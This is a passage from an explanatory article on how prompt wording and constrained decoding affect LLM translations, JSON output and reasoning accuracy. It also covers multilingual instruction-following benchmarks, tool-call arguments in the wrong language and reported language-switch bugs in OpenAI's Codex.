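| T5Gemma | 53.7% | 72.4% | 82.7% |
| Tower-Plus 72B | 94.9% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |

The extra words greatly changed Gemma's results but had little effect on Qwen3 or Tower-Plus, a model tuned for translation. Gemma, Llama and Aya did worse when asked for a translation without the extra words than when given the labels. This may be because a polite request looks more like the start of a conversation.

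The third prompt probably worked even better than the table suggests. The keyword search still flagged explanations in 2.6 to 3.3 percent of outputs from most of the models, but such similar rates in such different models suggest false alarms.

The instruction reduced wrong-language output too, mostly because the explanations had often been in English. But T5Gemma still wrote 14 percent of its outputs in the wrong language. Briakou and colleagues also report that asking for the translation "and nothing else" works quite well, although it may not prevent refusals.

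### How constrained decoding forces valid JSON

Software often needs several pieces of information from one answer, so developers commonly ask for JSON, a text format that puts each piece in a named field, such as `{"in_stock": true}`. A missing bracket or a sentence before the JSON can make the whole answer unreadable to the program.

Constrained decoding prevents this by removing tokens that would break the format. At each step, the software works out which tokens the format allows next, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

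$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C} P(s)$$

Here $P(s_t)$ is the model's own probability for a token, and $V_C$ is the set of allowed tokens. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Dividing by $Z_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a shop's program requires `true` or `false` after `"in_stock":`, and the model is considering three tokens:

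| Next token | Before masking | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| true | 0.40 | Yes | 0.80 |
| false | 0.10 | Yes | 0.20 |

The result is now certain to be valid, but it will probably be wrong if the product is out of stock. Valid JSON can also contain text in the wrong language, because a field for a German translation accepts any string, including an English sentence.

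*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes another weakness of masking, which is that it checks only the next token. For example, a form might accept only "north-east" or "south", while the model gives "north-west" a probability of 59 percent, "north-east" 1 percent and "south" 40 percent. The mask allows the first token "north-", which has a probability of 60 percent, and then blocks "west". The software therefore produces "north-east" 60 percent of the time. If it chose between the two valid answers according to their full probabilities, it would produce "north-east" only about 2 percent of the time. More elaborate methods approximate that choice, but calculating it exactly is usually impractical.

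### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format requirements could sharply reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its last two columns compare a simple request for JSON with one that also specified the fields, both without masking.

| Model | Ordinary text | JSON | JSON with set fields |
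|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Tam and colleagues conclude that unreadable answers were not the main cause of the decline. But in their own data, 60 percent of Claude's JSON answers to these problems and 23 percent of Llama's had parsing errors, which casts doubt on that conclusion for those two models. GPT-3.5 had almost no parsing errors, so its decline needs another explanation. Llama's 38-point drop on a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names needs one too, because Llama also made very few parsing errors there.

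The order of the fields can greatly affect accuracy. On the letter puzzle, GPT-3.5's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time, so the reasoning came too late to help. But on classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat ordinary text, perhaps because it limited the model to the available options.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt argues that the comparison was unfair because one JSON prompt instructed the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or identifying the tool. With a better prompt and a worked example, Llama 3 8B scored 77 percent on the letter puzzle with constrained decoding and 73 percent without it. That gap is only about six answers on a 150-question test, and Kurt's company, .txt, promotes structured generation, but his criticism of the prompt is still sound.

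Kurt also showed that scores depend heavily on how the scoring software extracts answers. The same recorded answers scored 35 percent with a strict search pattern, 57 percent when another model extracted the answers, and 61 percent with a more flexible pattern. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar effect with Qwen3-8B, whose unchanged GSM8K answers scored between 54.6 and 90.4 percent under three extraction rules. An apparent loss of reasoning ability can therefore be a failure of the scoring software to find the answer.

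Lee and colleagues measured separately how asking for a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. They tested six models with downloadable weights on maths, science and logic, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it by masking lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the loss remained when the models were shown examples or a description of the format. Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

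However, masking had a large effect on GPT-5.4-nano. Its maths accuracy fell by 2.7 points when the researchers asked for XML and by 59.4 points when they enforced it. Verma blames enforcement in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request".

Nguyen and colleagues give a mathematical argument in the other direction. If the reasoning is already fixed and the format allows the correct answer, $Y^*$, then

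$$\text{accuracy with masking} = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^*)$$

The inequality holds because every $Z_t$ is at most 1. In the stock example, if `true` is correct, accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.80. In the compass example, the probability of "south" stays at 0.40, so masking replaces one wrong answer with another without making the right one less likely.

The proof applies only if a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a mistake, so "Yes" scores zero even though a person would accept it. It also doesn't cover masking the reasoning, because removing tokens there can change the argument that follows. In one experiment that met these conditions, Nguyen and colleagues gave models identical reasoning and masked only the final answer. Accuracy on the letter puzzle rose from 60.7 to 66.1 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8 to 89.9 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

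Enforcing the format of a finished answer is fairly safe, but a format that restricts or displaces the reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard maths problems and found that accuracy fell by 9 points in JSON mode, which was not statistically significant, and by 26 points when the prompt requested a detailed JSON format. Accuracy was only 10 percent when the model had to reply through a function call, because it wrote the call's arguments without any visible reasoning first.

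Developers can avoid much of this loss by letting the model reason before it has to follow the format. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) start masking only after the model writes a trigger token. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step. On writing tasks, asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX lowered its quality score by 6.8 points when it wrote and formatted in one step, but by only 0.5 points when it used two. The second step adds time and cost, and the model may alter the content while reformatting it.

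### Format instructions in other languages

Most of this research used English prompts. Tests in other languages usually adapt IFEval, a set of English prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. *M-IFEval* (2025) covers French, Japanese and Spanish. GPT-4o did best on the English test, but OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Sonnet beat it on the multilingual one. Some of the strongest models failed at basic tasks such as controlling the use of special characters.

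*IndicIFEval* (2026) tests models in 14 Indian languages. Models generally followed instructions about structure but had much more trouble including exact keywords or working across languages. This may be because a keyword may need a different ending to fit the sentence, whereas a bullet point is the same in every language. Results in Hindi were close to those in English, but the gap was wider in languages with less data. Larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap.

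*SEIF* (2026) reports that all the leading models tested on Multi-IF failed to follow instructions more often with each additional turn of conversation, and that error rates were especially high in languages with non-Latin scripts. Multi-IF's prompts were translated from English, though, and *CAPITU* (2026), which presents a test for Brazilian Portuguese, points out that rules designed for English may not suit other languages. For instance, a rule about capital letters can't apply to Hindi or Chinese, which have none.

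### Tool calls with arguments in the wrong language

An AI agent uses other software by writing a tool call, which names a function and supplies its input values, called arguments. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, describe models that pick the right function but write an argument in the wrong language. In their example, a customer orders food in Spanish, and the model sends the order to the restaurant's system in English. The meaning is correct and the call may be valid JSON, but a system that expects Spanish will reject it.

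Standard tests count this as a generic error, so Chauhan and colleagues scored separately whether the model made a call, chose the right function, filled in every argument and used the right language. They then trained models on Spanish examples and tested them in Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch. Ordinary fine-tuning fixed much of the problem. Reinforcement learning with rewards for the right language added only small gains, mostly on unfamiliar functions and in preserving general reasoning ability.

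The benchmark can't show how common the failure is in everyday use, because the researchers selected 832 exchanges that either contained a translated argument or had already caused the error. These made up about 16 percent of the full dataset.

A model can also match the user's language when it shouldn't, by translating a value that a tool needs in a fixed form. *BabelArena* (2026), a multilingual test for agents, has an error category for this mistake. A Spanish customer's description of a dish should stay in Spanish, but a status code such as "pending" may have to stay in English. Constrained decoding can limit the status to a fixed list of codes, but it can't check whether the free-text description is in Spanish.

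### Language switches in Codex

A bug in constrained decoding can also cause language switches. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting worse. One problem the Codex team found, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), was a subtle bug in constrained sampling that led to token sequences unlike those the model had learned from. The team confirmed that the bug could explain reports of answers changing language partway through. It affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, and as of October 31, OpenAI planned to release a fix within days.

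In the example that OpenAI published, Codex explained in English where a program used a certain function, then finished in Korean. The Korean text gave sensible advice on what to change if the user removed the function, so the model was still doing the task, but in the wrong language. The report doesn't specify which tokens the bug affected. In general, an incorrect mask can force a model to continue from text it would almost never have generated, where its predictions are less reliable. The bug differs from the serving faults at Anthropic and in ChatGPT, which came from errors in calculating or selecting tokens.

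In early 2026, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, that Chinese gambling phrases were appearing in messages and code, apparently when Codex tried to edit a file. Other users posted similar output from GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Chat. In several cases, the text of a failed tool call appeared in the reply, mixed with advertisements for lottery sites. One user said the output repeated until they restarted their server.

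Users suggested that spam had contaminated the training data, that the software had misread the tool calls, or that there had been a security breach. One user saw the problem only in long conversations, and did not see it when they tried the same task with an older model. OpenAI's support staff asked for the details needed to trace the requests, but nobody in the discussion established a cause. These reports came months after the planned fix for the 2025 bug, and no evidence connects the two problems.
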